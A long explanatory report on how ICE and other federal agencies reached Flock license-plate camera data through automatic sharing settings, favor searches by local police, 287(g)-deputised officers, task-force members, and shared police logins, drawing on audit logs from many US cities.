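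The city's first Flock camera went live on August 14, 2024, at the corner of Charleston and San Antonio roads. National lookup was on for that camera until some time in November, and several federal agencies ran searches that included it. The city named offices of the federal firearms bureau (ATF) in Kentucky and Nashville, Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, an Air Force base in Ohio, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and Lake Mead National Recreation Area. It did not name ICE or any other part of DHS.

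DHS is unlikely to have gained access to Mountain View's data through a trial account, because HSI's trial did not start until March 2025, months after the city had left the national pool. Mountain View shows that shared lookups could open a city's camera to federal agencies without the police knowing, but it is not a case of ICE obtaining the city's data.

According to the city, Flock kept no records for that period that would show whether the federal searches gave the agencies any plate data. The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, obtained a log of the searches, but the police had blacked out the reason for each one, saying the field might contain personal information.

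Statewide lookup lasted much longer and covered far more cameras. It was on from the start of the program until January 5, 2026, when the police found it and switched it off. By then it covered all 29 of the city's working cameras. The thirtieth went up later that month.

The city had approved roughly 75 California agencies to search its data. The Mountain View Voice found that more than 250 others had searched it through statewide lookup, running about 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. Any of those agencies could have passed a result to a federal agent, but the reasons for the searches are blacked out, so the log doesn't show whether any did. Police Chief Mike Canfield said an initial review had found nothing that "jumped off the page."

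Approval did not always keep the data in California either. The El Cajon police, an approved agency, ran about 7,000 searches that included Mountain View's cameras during the same period. The state's attorney general was suing El Cajon at the time for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View removed the El Cajon police from the network after the newspaper asked about the department.

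The police said they had audited the system regularly but mostly checked their own officers' searches. They looked more closely at outside searches only after the newspaper requested the records, first in July 2025. "Why wasn't it caught sooner? I couldn't tell you," Canfield said. The department turned off all its cameras in early February, and the city council voted unanimously on February 24 to end the contract.

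### Who turned the setting on

Mountain View said Flock had turned on national lookup without the police department's permission or knowledge. Canfield said Flock had not told the department when the setting went on or off. If the city is right, Flock's October claim that it never enrolls customers in automatic sharing was false.

In an email to California agencies on February 3, 2026, Flock Safety conceded that some communities in the state had shared data with outsiders and that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped. It also wrote that every agency can always see its sharing settings. If that was true in 2024, Mountain View's police could have noticed the problem themselves, even if Flock had caused it.

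In March, Flock Safety went further in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California*, acknowledging that out-of-state police had been able to search the networks of some California agencies, including Ventura County, for part of 2025. The company called this access "inadvertent" and accepted "full accountability" for it. It wrote that in some cases, limits in its earlier logging made it "impossible to determine a specific cause." If the company cannot tell how some networks became open, it cannot rule out that its own staff or software opened them, though this does not prove that its staff ticked the boxes.

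### Los Altos and Palo Alto

Officials in Los Altos, next to Mountain View, made the same accusation, telling the local news site San José Spotlight that Flock had enabled national and statewide lookup on the city's network without asking. The log for the first two months of 2025 contains 20 searches by out-of-state police who gave "immigration violation" as the reason.

The city manager, Gabriel Engeland, argued that the log lists agencies active across the wider Flock network and does not show that they searched Los Altos's data. Flock and the University of Washington researchers describe a Network Audit differently, but one entry partly supports his argument. An immigration search appeared in the city's log even though the officer had set a filter to exclude every network outside Arizona. Engeland said the city believed no one had improperly accessed its data but that "this can ultimately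 only be confirmed by Flock."

Palo Alto's police found a similar problem dating from before the second Trump administration. The city's police chief, James Reifschneider, said in a statement that the department had learned only in December 2025 that its cameras had been in the national pool (Reifschneider, 2026). Flock had removed them by late October 2024. The chief's review found no searches by ICE, CBP or DHS, and none that appeared to concern immigration. The lack of searches by these agencies is unsurprising because the HSI and CBP trials had not yet begun.

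Reifschneider said national lookup began in late 2023. In a story republished by San José Spotlight (2026), the Palo Alto Weekly reported finding earlier searches by outsiders in the logs, from July 12 of that year. The outsiders included the ATF, the National Park Service and an account called "Flock Safety Sales," which ran two searches on July 12 and two more the next day.

The chief also said that no out-of-state or federal agency had received any of the city's data, because none of their searches had matched a plate in its records. The department had worked with Flock to confirm this. But Flock had told Mountain View that it could not determine whether searches there had returned anything, and the two periods overlap by more than two months. Neither city's statement explains why Flock could determine this for one city but not the other.

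Palo Alto wanted an independent check, but its city auditor could not do it because Baker Tilly, the consulting firm that runs the auditor's office, also has Flock as a client. By late August 2026, the city council was hiring an outside firm instead, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

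## Searches that local police ran for ICE

The shared lookups that gave the Border Patrol access to so many cameras also gave access to thousands of police departments, so ICE could have plates searched without a Flock account of its own. An ICE agent could give a plate number to an officer at any of those departments, who would search Flock and pass on the results.

There is more published evidence of local police running searches at ICE's request than of any other way federal agencies gained access to Flock's network. Some of that evidence predates the 2025 trial accounts for HSI and CBP, and some dates from January 2026, months after Flock said it had paused its federal trials.

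### How a request travels

In November 2021, a crime analyst at HSI emailed an analyst at the police department in Medford, Oregon, asking for a license-plate reader check on two vehicles. "Here you go," the Medford analyst replied, adding that the search went back only to January 1, 2019, and offering to look further. 404 Media's *Emails Reveal the Casual Surveillance Alliance Between ICE and Local Police* published the exchange in 2025. In 2024, the Medford analyst asked for a favor in return while helping another department with a suspected sex crime. The same HSI employee agreed to run plates through the federal government's own plate-reader system at the Canadian border.

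The article describes the 2021 lookup as a Flock search, which is doubtful because the search covered almost three years and Flock customers have usually kept their records for only 30 days. Medford's police also used a competing system, Vigilant, so the older records may have come from Vigilant. Even so, a Flock search would have taken the same two emails, and the exchange is the clearest published example of a request and its answer.

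Information for Public Use, an anonymous research group, obtained the emails through a public records request. The emails also show an informal circle called the Southern Oregon Analyst Group, whose members included local and state police, an FBI analyst and someone from HSI. In 2023 the members introduced themselves by listing the surveillance tools they could use. An analyst from Medford listed Flock and Vigilant and invited anyone who needed a plate search to get in touch. A specialist at the Ashland police, whose city had no cameras of its own, wrote, "I love any opportunity to search for something through Flock."

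Medford's police told 404 Media that the emails showed only one search for a DHS analyst and that the department's cooperation with ICE was legal. The reporters' deadline was too short to find out whether the 2021 case concerned immigration or whether there was a criminal warrant. Kelly Simon, legal director of the ACLU of Oregon, argued that federal agents should get a warrant before asking for such data. A warrant application would have recorded the purpose of the search.

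Agents can request searches without knowing a particular officer. In June 2025, agents from HSI and other agencies emailed police mailing lists in Washington State, asking members to run Flock searches for them. Officers in several western Washington jurisdictions did so, according to the blog DivestSPD, whose account is cited in a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. It makes little difference if most recipients ignore such an email, because a single officer with national lookup can search thousands of networks.

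Andrew Perley, deputy police chief in Glencoe, Illinois, a village north of Chicago, told 404 Media that one of his department's searches was "an informal request from Homeland Security Investigations" about a crime unrelated to immigration. If that is right, the search was not part of the deportation campaign and did not break the state's ban on using plate data for immigration enforcement. His statement does confirm that HSI could get a Flock search by asking local police for one.

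### The Danville log

Glencoe's search came to light through records from Danville, a small city in eastern Illinois. Researchers who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation requested the Danville police department's Network Audit and shared it with 404 Media. The log covered June 1, 2024, to May 5, 2025, and contained millions of searches by police around the country.

The researchers filtered the log for immigration-related words in the reason field and found more than 4,000 searches. Officers had typed "immigration," "illegal immigration," "ICE," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO," the last referring to ICE's deportation arm. On March 6, 2025, Dallas police entered "ICE+ERO" for a series of searches that covered 6,674 networks and 77,771 cameras or other devices. ERO is not known to have had a Flock account, but a police department willing to search on its behalf could reach nearly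 the whole network.

Searches mentioning ICE appeared under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But every search that gave "immigration" as its reason took place after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, even though the log covers more than seven months before the inauguration and only three and a half after it. Some officers may have started using a new word for work they already did, but the simpler explanation is that what police were searching for changed, given the new administration's push for local help with deportations.

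404 Media asked departments about their searches. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had been helping Homeland Security catch a member of a nationwide shoplifting ring that had stolen millions of dollars in goods. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said a search marked "immigration" came from a traffic stop with signs of possible human trafficking. It added that it was still arranging training and writing policies for immigration enforcement. The police chief in Palos Heights, Illinois, did not know why an officer assigned to a federal drug task force had entered "immigration violation." The other agencies that had typed "immigration" did not respond.

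These answers are weak evidence about the 4,000 searches as a whole. Most of the answers came from Illinois departments, which had a legal reason to describe their searches as criminal investigations, although Evanston's explanation is specific enough to be plausible. Police in states that allow immigration searches had less need to explain theirs and mostly stayed silent.

404 Media's count of 4,000 includes both searches made for federal agencies and searches that only had a potential immigration focus, so it is not the number of requests from ICE. An officer who typed "immigration" may have been answering an agent's request, acting alone, or using immigration powers delegated by ICE. The log doesn't show which, so the best evidence of actual requests comes from the few departments that confirmed one.

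Danville's police chief, Chris Yates, said the log did not show the city's officers searching plate data for ICE or anyone else on immigration matters, and the mayor, Rickey Williams Jr., said, "Long-story-short, what is being alleged is not happening." Yates was right about the log, because it was a Network Audit, which lists only searches by outsiders. But the investigation was about those outside searches of Danville's cameras, and Yates did not answer further questions about them.

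Flock replied that its customers own their data and that sharing requires a "double opt-in," in which both agencies agree. But Dallas and Danville had apparently agreed only to join the national pool, not to share with each other. Flock also cited the Danville log as proof that its tools could be audited. An anonymous source at the company told 404 Media that they had not known local police were using the system with ICE, and that they were "disappointed, but not surprised."

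### What Texas police typed

A few days later, the Texas news outlet The Barbed Wire checked the same file for searches by police in its own state. Its article *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* counted 307 that mentioned immigration, ICE, DHS or a related term. Texas agencies ran 91 of them in the last seven months of 2024 and 216 in the first four months of 2025, a rise from 13 a month to more than 50.

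Some of the increase could come from more agencies joining the national pool, but the reasons for the searches also changed. Nearly 70% of the 2024 searches concerned HSI. In 2025, more than 83% had an explicit immigration reason, and almost all of the rest mentioned HSI.

Houston police ran 109 of the 2025 searches, giving "immigration" as the reason for 106 and "immigration enforcement" for the other three. The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, ran 50, with reasons such as "ICE Operation" and "ICE Support." Dallas police ran 17, all marked "ICE+ERO." Midland police and the Montgomery County sheriff ran two each.

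"ICE Support" and "ICE+ERO" fairly clearly refer to helping ICE. Houston's entries are more ambiguous because they don't name a federal agency. Houston police confirmed to The Barbed Wire that they had a Flock contract but would not discuss the searches. Dallas police did not explain the entries, but replied that under one of their general orders the department "does not enforce immigration laws." That statement and the entries could both be accurate if Dallas officers looked up the plates and ERO made the arrests. The other three agencies did not respond.

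The real Texas total was probably higher. Danville's log contains only searches that included Danville's cameras, so a search limited to Texas would not appear in it.

### Why a search in Texas can reach cameras in Illinois

Texas banned sanctuary policies in 2017, so its police can generally help ICE without breaking state law. Illinois forbids its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement. National lookup includes cameras from both states, and the software ran the Texas searches on cameras in Danville, Illinois, even when officers had typed "immigration" as the reason.

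Illinois can punish or restrict its own police departments, but it has little power over an officer in Houston. It requires a promise from outside agencies, but the Danville log records such searches anyway. A department in a restrictive state can block them more reliably by leaving the national pool, but its own officers then lose access to cameras elsewhere.

Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Barbed Wire that Danville's residents might not know Texans were searching their data. He argued that plate readers were especially useful to ICE in places that refused it other help.

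California bans sharing plate data with other states, but in June 2025, 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reported that police outside the state had also repeatedly searched California cameras for ICE. 404 Media said the California agencies were legally responsible because they had opted in to sharing. Mountain View later disputed that it had opted in, saying Flock had turned on sharing for the city's cameras.

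#### Virginia

Two investigations in Virginia show that a department's promise about its own officers can achieve little. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism at WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster, first used the log that 404 Media had shared and found about 50 immigration-related searches connected with five counties (Fairfax, Chesterfield, Isle of Wight, Loudoun and Stafford) between June 2024 and April 2025.

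The center then obtained audit logs from within Virginia and counted nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches of the state's Flock network over twelve months, WHRO reported. The logs belonged to the Mecklenburg County sheriff and the police in Bridgewater, a town of about 6,600 people with five Flock cameras. The logs covered June 1, 2024, to June 21, 2025, and contained 12.7 million searches, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Virginia Data Drop*.

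The larger count comes from logs of searches that reached cameras in Virginia, including searches by officers elsewhere, so the jump from 50 to nearly 3,000 does not mean that the state's police suddenly began helping ICE far more often. WHRO found that more than 4,000 agencies around the country had searched the Virginia systems, although local departments had promised not to share or use their data for immigration enforcement. A sheriff's own deputies could keep that promise while the office's cameras remained open to police who had not made it.

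The Virginia and Danville totals can't simply be added together, because one nationwide search could appear in both.

#### Spokane County

Washington's law leaves a narrower gap. It bans giving nonpublic personal information to federal immigration authorities only "in a noncriminal matter," and it exempts disclosures that other laws require. If a police department in Georgia obtains a Spokane County camera record and an officer there gives it to ICE, the disclosure to ICE comes from someone who doesn't work for Washington State. State Senator Marko Liias said this kind of access "violates the spirit" of the law.

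The county's log suggests that local police often ran searches for ICE. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025), a joint investigation with the University of Washington researchers, examined outside searches of the sheriff's cameras from January 1 to June 23, 2025. At least 45 out-of-state agencies ran more than 1,000 immigration-related searches. In more than 700 of those searches, most of them by police in Florida, Georgia and Texas, the only reason entered was "ICE".

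Some other entries are harder to explain as criminal investigations. One reason was "immigration overstay," which presumably means that someone stayed after a visa expired, ordinarily a civil violation rather than a crime. Another was "Ice pick-up," which suggests that an officer was trying to find someone for ICE to arrest, although the log does not record whether ICE arrested anyone.

Spokane County deputies themselves did not appear to have run searches for ICE or the Border Patrol. They had run at least 167 for the ATF, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US Marshals Service, and only one of those included a case number. Sheriff John Nowels told RANGE Media that the office did not run searches for civil immigration detainers, which are requests to hold someone for deportation. He said deputies would help HSI with a human trafficking case and that doing so would be legal. The wording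 of the law supports this if the case is criminal, but that is hard for anyone outside the office to check without case numbers.

The University of Washington researchers found thousands of similar searches by agencies around the country in logs from three sheriffs' offices and 16 police departments in the state. Officers ran these searches from January through August 2025 and typed reasons such as "ICE," "ERO" and "criminal alien."

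### Searches by Washington's own police

Out-of-state police ran most of the immigration searches in the Washington logs. The University of Washington researchers found only one clear case of a Washington agency searching for ICE. The Yakima County sheriff ran two searches on May 23, 2025, both marked "ICE." The researchers concluded that these searches "almost certainly" broke state law, since ICE mainly enforces immigration law.

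A one-word entry is reasonable grounds for suspicion but not enough to support the conclusion. HSI is also part of ICE, and the state law allows help with criminal cases. The researchers did not know whether the searches had led to any immigration enforcement and had asked for more records to find out.

Four more entries in the Washington logs mention HSI or appear to name one of its agents:

- January 30, 2025: Kent police search their own cameras and those of at least four other departments for "HSI assist."
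- April 17: Richland police run two searches for "HSI Investigation – Intel," one of them across 82 networks.
- May 13: Renton police run three searches for a named special agent. The name matches that of an HSI agent in court documents and news reports.
- July 24: Kent police again enter "HSI assist" and search cameras belonging to at least four other departments.

Any of these searches could have been part of an ordinary criminal investigation. HSI also did not depend on its trial account, which ran from March 3 to May 1 by Flock's dates. The January search came before the trial, and those in May and July came after it. Richland's search came during the trial, when HSI could have searched for itself, so some agents may have lacked a login or found it easier to ask local police.

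### School cameras in Texas

By the end of 2025, police were searching school cameras for immigration cases as well. In *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown*, an investigation for The 74, Keierleber analyzed the logs of the Alvin school district, south of Houston, which has about 30,000 students and eight Flock cameras. In about a month, from December 2025 to early January 2026, more than 3,100 police agencies ran more than 733,000 searches that included those cameras. Thirty agencies, some as far away as Florida and Indiana, gave immigration-related reasons for 620 of the searches.

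These logs are more informative than Danville's because many officers chose their reasons from a menu that separated civil from criminal immigration cases. The civil category covers cases such as finding someone who is in the country unlawfully. Officers searched for civil reasons more than twice as often as they searched for immigrants suspected or convicted of a crime. Some may have picked the wrong option, as Texas City police said their officers had. Even so, the civil searches make it seem unlikely that police were mainly helping federal agents catch traffickers and other serious criminals.

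The most direct confirmation of a DHS request came from police in Carrollton, Georgia, who had run some of the immigration searches in the logs. Lieutenant Blake Hitchcock told Keierleber that federal agents had been working with an officer who had access to Flock, "and they asked him to run it and they did." He said the department would assist agents who asked for help with an immigration case, "no questions asked," but he would not discuss particular cases.

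The Carrollton officer could search the school district's cameras without selecting them, because the district had put them in the national pool. Keierleber found no evidence that school districts were using the cameras for immigration enforcement or knew that others were. Alvin's settings suggest that its own officers could not search the district's cameras for immigration purposes, but officers elsewhere did so.

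In *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026), Piedmont Exedra's republished version of the investigation, Randi Weingarten said that ICE needs a judicial warrant to access schools. Her teachers' union had sued over immigration enforcement at schools. But Flock does not require a warrant for a plate search. If a school's camera had photographed a parent's car, a police officer in another state could look up the time and place and pass them to ICE without anyone entering the school.

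Keierleber also found a rare link between searches and arrests. Justin West, a Galveston County constable, said searches in the Alvin log had led to several arrests. But his deputies were using immigration powers under a 287(g) agreement, so ICE may not have requested those searches.

In January 2026, nine state and local agencies, including the Nebraska State Patrol and the Tennessee Highway Patrol, ran immigration-related searches that included cameras at Ball State University in Indiana. Florida's wildlife police, who had 287(g) powers, did the same, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

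### Police in New York

In August 2026, two civil-rights groups, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, reported similar searches by police in New York. S.T.O.P.'s *Flock Favors* describes searches explicitly related to ICE in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga. Some were for drivers whom police did not suspect of any crime.

The wording varied by department. Nassau County police entered "Immigration (civil/administrative)," and Beacon's entry was nearly the same, according to La Voz, a Hudson Valley publication. Glen Cove police wrote only "ICE," and Cheektowaga police wrote "Wanted by ICE." Nassau's and Beacon's entries are stronger evidence of civil immigration work, because someone "wanted by ICE" could be a suspect in one of HSI's criminal cases.

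S.T.O.P. also suspects that police hid other immigration searches behind vague reasons. It points to patterns in searches by the State Police, the New York State Intelligence Center and the police in Lancaster, near Buffalo. This evidence is weaker because officers everywhere type "investigation" or "inv" for all kinds of searches. A search logged that way may have been run for ICE, but the entry alone doesn't prove it.

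New York has since restricted this kind of help. The Local Cops, Local Crimes Act, in force since August 25, 2026, bans both formal and informal cooperation with ICE, according to S.T.O.P. The group believes the ban covers Flock searches that officers routinely run at ICE's request for people suspected of no crime. The ban on informal cooperation matters because an agent could get help just by asking. La Voz noted that some of the departments that apparently helped ICE had no 287(g) agreement with it.

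The state attorney general's new Office of Immigrant Trust has to enforce the law, but it will struggle to find searches whose purpose officers did not record. S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice therefore want every search to include a specific reason, a case number and the name of the person who ran it.

### The Atlantic's investigation

In November 2026, *The Atlantic* published an article about ICE's use of license-plate readers, including Flock's. Chad Marlow, a senior policy counselor at the ACLU, told the magazine that ICE agents got around their lack of access to Flock by asking state and local police to run searches. According to Wilkins's summary of Marlow's account, the agents had obtained thousands of lookups this way. Marlow said that officers had entered reasons such as "hehehe" and "LOL" for searches and that there were "no actual speed bumps within the system."

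According to Wilkins's headline, ICE is "spiking" its use of Flock cameras, but the article gives no figures for earlier and later periods. Marlow's figure of "thousands" is consistent with the logs from Washington State and Danville, Virginia, but it is not evidence of a new surge in late 2026.

Other findings from that month concern different sources of plate data. Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) summarizes a November 23 investigation, apparently the same article, which reported that ICE officers were scanning plates at random despite DHS privacy limits. ICE was also moving to extend a contract for nationwide plate data. If Flock is right that it has no contract with DHS, this one must be with another company.

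*Cameras Built to Catch Criminals Are Helping ICE Hunt Immigrants* (Brown, 2026) mentions federal agents using plate cameras to identify people for deportation, and civil-rights concerns in Washington, D.C. An arrest that began with a plate scan did not necessarily involve Flock, since ICE can scan plates itself and buy data from other sources.

About three dozen politicians had written to ICE's acting director, David Venturella, in late October to complain of "the quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system" beyond meaningful public oversight, according to Wilkins. But ICE still depended on cooperative police for its Flock searches. The Washington Examiner reported in August 2026 that ICE had signed cooperation agreements with state and local agencies in more than 2,300 jurisdictions.

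## Police accounts used by federal agents, task-force members and deputised officers

Many of those agreements let local officers do immigration work themselves, so ICE does not have to ask for each search. Other police officers work on federal task forces, and some departments have let federal agents use their accounts. Flock's logs list all of these searches under a local police department, but some entries include more information than others about who ran the search.

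| Who searches | What the log shows | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer with immigration powers from ICE | The officer and the officer's agency | That the officer has those powers |
| A police officer on a federal task force | The officer and the officer's agency | The task force, unless the officer types it |
| A federal employee with a personal login at a police department | The employee, listed under the police department | The employee's real agency |
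| A federal agent using an officer's password | The officer and the officer's agency | The agent |

### Officers with immigration powers

Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act allows ICE to give state and local officers some of the powers of immigration officers. A police agency signs an agreement and nominates officers, and ICE trains them. Two of the three main versions of the program concern people already in jail. Under the third, the task force model, officers on ordinary duty can stop and question people about immigration violations and arrest them with an ICE supervisor's approval. DHS told NPR that the training takes 40 hours (Michigan Public, 2026).

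Despite its name, the task force model is separate from the drug and fraud task forces that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the FBI run. It is the version most likely to lead to plate searches, because officers working in a jail already know where the person is.

The 287(g) program has grown quickly. ICE had 135 agreements in January 2025, before Donald Trump returned to office, according to Kocher, in *ICE's 287(g) Enforcement Program Reaches 1,000 Active Agreements Across 40 States*. Many agencies signed in late August and early September 2025, which helped bring the total to about 1,000. By June 15, 2026, ICE had 1,959 agreements, including 1,273 task force agreements, according to its *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287(g) INA* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, ILRC (2026), an immigration-law group, had counted 1,070 task force agreements.

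The Washington Examiner's figure of more than 2,300 jurisdictions may be a count of agreements. If so, the number of agencies would be lower, because an agency can sign more than one agreement, as Kocher points out.

*Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), a study for the immigration-reform group FWD.us, estimated that ICE had deputised more than 29,000 state and local officers, twice as many as in February. ICE employs about 11,600 deportation officers of its own. NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026) described the 29,000 as everyone deputised between January 2025 and October 2026, so some may since have left the program.

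#### Florida's wildlife police

In August 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 officers of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission in the program. These officers normally protect endangered species and investigate boating cases. In January 2026 they ran 38 Flock searches for immigration reasons, each across more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

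The searches became public because they included cameras at Ball State University in Indiana. David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports, obtained the university's Network Audit through a public records request and shared it with 404 Media. The wildlife officers may have run other immigration searches that month without including Ball State's cameras.

Their reasons included "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.," "Immigration (criminal) - I.C.E." and "Immigration (criminal) - General Criminal Investigation." 404 Media describes the searches as lookups for ICE. The first two labels support that, but the third could cover the officers' own criminal cases. The labels don't show whether an ICE agent asked about a particular plate or a wildlife officer chose it. The commission did not respond to the reporters, but the governor's office confirmed that it works with ICE and said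 that every Florida state law-enforcement agency has a 287(g) agreement.

Nine other agencies ran immigration-related searches that included Ball State's cameras that month:

- In Florida, the Brevard County sheriff and the police in Sarasota County and Fort Pierce
- In Indiana, the Grant County sheriff and police in Lake County
- The Texas and Mississippi departments of public safety
- The Nebraska State Patrol
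- The Tennessee Highway Patrol

The Florida governor's statement covers only state agencies. Officers with no immigration powers may have run some of the other searches as ordinary favors for ICE.

Florida's state troopers were searching on a larger scale a year earlier. WKMS's *Louisville police share data with national immigration dragnet* (2025), an investigation by the Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting, found about 1,700 immigration-related searches of Louisville's cameras in the first half of 2025. The Florida Highway Patrol ran about 22% of them, or roughly 370. The Kentucky reporters cited an analysis by the news outlet Suncoast Searchlight, which found that many of the patrol's immigration searches took place around the time of a Florida operation that led to more than 1,100 arrests. The timing suggests that troopers used Flock to help find people during the operation, although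 the logs don't link any search to an arrest.

A Florida trooper told the Washington Examiner that ICE agents call with a car they are looking for. If they can show a warrant for the driver's arrest or deportation, the trooper checks when and where the car usually appears so the agents can plan where to stop it. ICE therefore asks officers to run some searches even in a state whose police have immigration powers.

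#### Whether these searches are lawful

A search by a deputised officer may be lawful even if its only purpose is deportation. Federal law allows ICE to delegate immigration powers, and Florida wants its officers to use them. The log can also accurately record the officer, the agency and immigration as the reason. The wildlife officers who chose "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." were more open about their purpose than the many officers elsewhere who typed only "investigation."

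A city may refuse to share data with federal agencies and still open its cameras to Florida's wildlife police through the national lookup pool. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the ACLU, told 404 Media that the growth of 287(g) had made the question of federal access "almost moot," because so many local officers now work closely with ICE. He is right about cities that exclude federal agencies but stay in the pool. He slightly overstates the general case, since a city can leave the pool and share only with departments it trusts.

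Flock's spokesperson told 404 Media that its product blocks immigration cooperation where the law forbids it. The spokesperson said customers elsewhere decide how to enforce the law.

#### New York's ban

New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act required police to end their 287(g) agreements by August 25, 2026. At least a dozen agencies, including the Nassau County police, still had one at the start of that week, according to FOX 5 NY's *New York's law banning police cooperation with ICE takes effect*. Officers deputised under Nassau's agreement may have run the "Immigration (civil/administrative)" searches that S.T.O.P. found there as part of their own immigration work, rather than at ICE's request.

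Fifteen sheriffs sued to block the law, CBS News reported in *15 New York sheriffs sue to stop law limiting agencies from cooperating*. Two days after the deadline, the state sued the Rensselaer County sheriff's office for allegedly keeping its agreement with ICE, according to *New York sues Rensselaer County sheriff over ICE agreement* (2026). Werkmeister (2026) reported in *Nassau joins lawsuit challenging Hochul's ICE cooperation ban law* that Nassau County had joined an August lawsuit against the law by November 20.

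The law may restrict plate searches less than S.T.O.P. believes. *Budget Legislation Affecting Interactions with Immigration Enforcement*, a bulletin from the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police to its members, interprets the ban on informal cooperation narrowly, as covering informal 287(g) agreements and informal deals to detain people for ICE. Another part of the law bars state and municipal employees from giving personal information to immigration authorities, but it exempts police officers and civilian staff who analyze or share intelligence. That exemption probably covers many of the crime analysts who run plate searches.

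The bulletin also says that the law does not expressly address federal task forces, and that officers can stay on those that actually investigate crimes. It warns chiefs that the state could investigate them for sharing a person's information with ICE. The bulletin is a police association's summary, not a court ruling. A Flock search run as a favor is therefore a legal risk for police in New York, but not clearly illegal.

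### Officers on federal task forces

The FBI, the DEA and HSI run task forces that include local police. An officer can join one without a 287(g) agreement and use the police department's Flock account. For example, a Louisville officer on a Homeland Security task force ran four searches in April 2025 with the reason "HSI." The city's police told the Kentucky reporters that this "falls squarely within his duties as a task force officer." If so, the log had the right name and a fair, though very short, reason.

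In 2025, however, the Trump administration authorized the DEA to enforce immigration law, and in March the firearms bureau, ATF, took on immigration work too. An officer who had joined a drug or gun task force could now have colleagues working on deportations.

In Atlanta, two people using police credentials ran 15 searches between March 20 and March 24, 2025, for reasons that suggest immigration enforcement. The Atlanta Community Press Collective reported the searches in *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show*, based on an audit that the police released in November, five months after the group requested it.

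One of the two was an Atlanta police investigator who ran 12 searches with some variation of "locate alien" as the reason. The department said the investigator, who has since retired, was on an FBI task force investigating transnational fraud. That explanation is possible, since a fraud suspect could well be a foreign citizen, but "locate alien" describes the person's immigration status and contains no reference to fraud.

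The other user entered a number followed by "ERO assist" for three searches. ERO is ICE's deportation arm, so these searches are harder to explain as criminal work. The police confirmed that the user was not a department employee. Atlanta Community Press Collective found a LinkedIn profile under the same name for an intelligence specialist at ATF in Atlanta. The matching name doesn't prove that they are the same person, but if they are, it would explain why someone outside the department was working with federal agents.

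Atlanta's police said they had "not assisted any federal law enforcement agencies with immigration enforcement activities this year." That is hard to reconcile with searches under the department's own credentials marked "ERO assist," though its leaders may have believed the statement.

### Federal staff with police logins

The second Atlanta user appears in the log under their own name, which suggests that they had a personal login at the police department. An ATF analyst had that kind of access in Richmond, Virginia. The city described it in detail in *ATF Access to RPD License Plate Readers Terminated* (2025).

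The analyst asked for access on February 7, 2025, to help ATF agents and task-force officers with investigations around Richmond. The police administrator in charge of the plate readers, who has since left the department, agreed. ATF was not doing immigration enforcement at the time, but it began the following month, while the analyst still had the login.

The analyst looked up 49 plates and received more than 400 results. According to the city, 35 of the plates related to the kinds of cases ATF usually handles, such as gun crime, and 14 to immigration cases HSI was pursuing. More than a quarter of the results related to four people who had escaped from an ICE detention center in Farmville, Virginia. This is one of the few publicly known instances of a federal employee's searches returning plate data.

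ATF said that all 14 immigration cases involved people who had committed a crime or had a criminal background, and that nobody was caught solely because of the plate data. Its local head, Anthony Spotswood, said all the searches concerned criminal activity and that one possible residency violation may have led the analyst to type "ICE." But the Kentucky reporters found that more than 100 searches of Louisville's cameras attributed to Richmond police in the first half of 2025 listed immigration-related reasons. Richmond's audit found no other outside user, so either the analyst gave such reasons far more often than Spotswood's account suggests, or Richmond's own officers did.

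Richmond's police discovered the problem because the analyst had typed "ICE" in the search field. On June 11, Flock alerted the new administrator that two of the analyst's searches with that term had reached Illinois data, which violated Illinois law. The alert might never have come if the analyst had typed "investigation" instead. The administrator ended the access within five minutes of realizing who had it.

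"If ATF had formally requested access for that purpose, I would have denied it," Police Chief Rick Edwards said. Richmond no longer gives any federal agency access to its plate readers.

### Shared passwords

When a federal agent uses a police officer's password, the search is logged under the officer's name. In his October 2025 letter to Flock, Wyden wrote that police had shared passwords with federal agents "in several cases," and that the agents had then run immigration searches. He did not list the cases, but local records describe at least two.

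#### Palos Heights

The "immigration violation" search that the Palos Heights police chief could not explain appeared under the name of a detective on a DEA task force. A DEA agent had run it with the detective's password in late January 2025, without the detective's knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. The news outlet Unraveled first reported the details, using group chats it obtained through a records request.

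The detective may not have known about this search. He did confirm that task-force members commonly used his login for Flock searches, according to a letter from Wyden and Krishnamoorthi (2025) to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Someone else may therefore have run other searches logged under his name, and the log does not show which.

#### Louisville

Before 2025, Wesley Troutman, a Louisville detective on a DEA task force, gave his Flock password to a DEA agent for drug investigations they were working on together. In February and March 2025, the agent used it for immigration searches without telling Troutman, according to the police investigation described in WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025).

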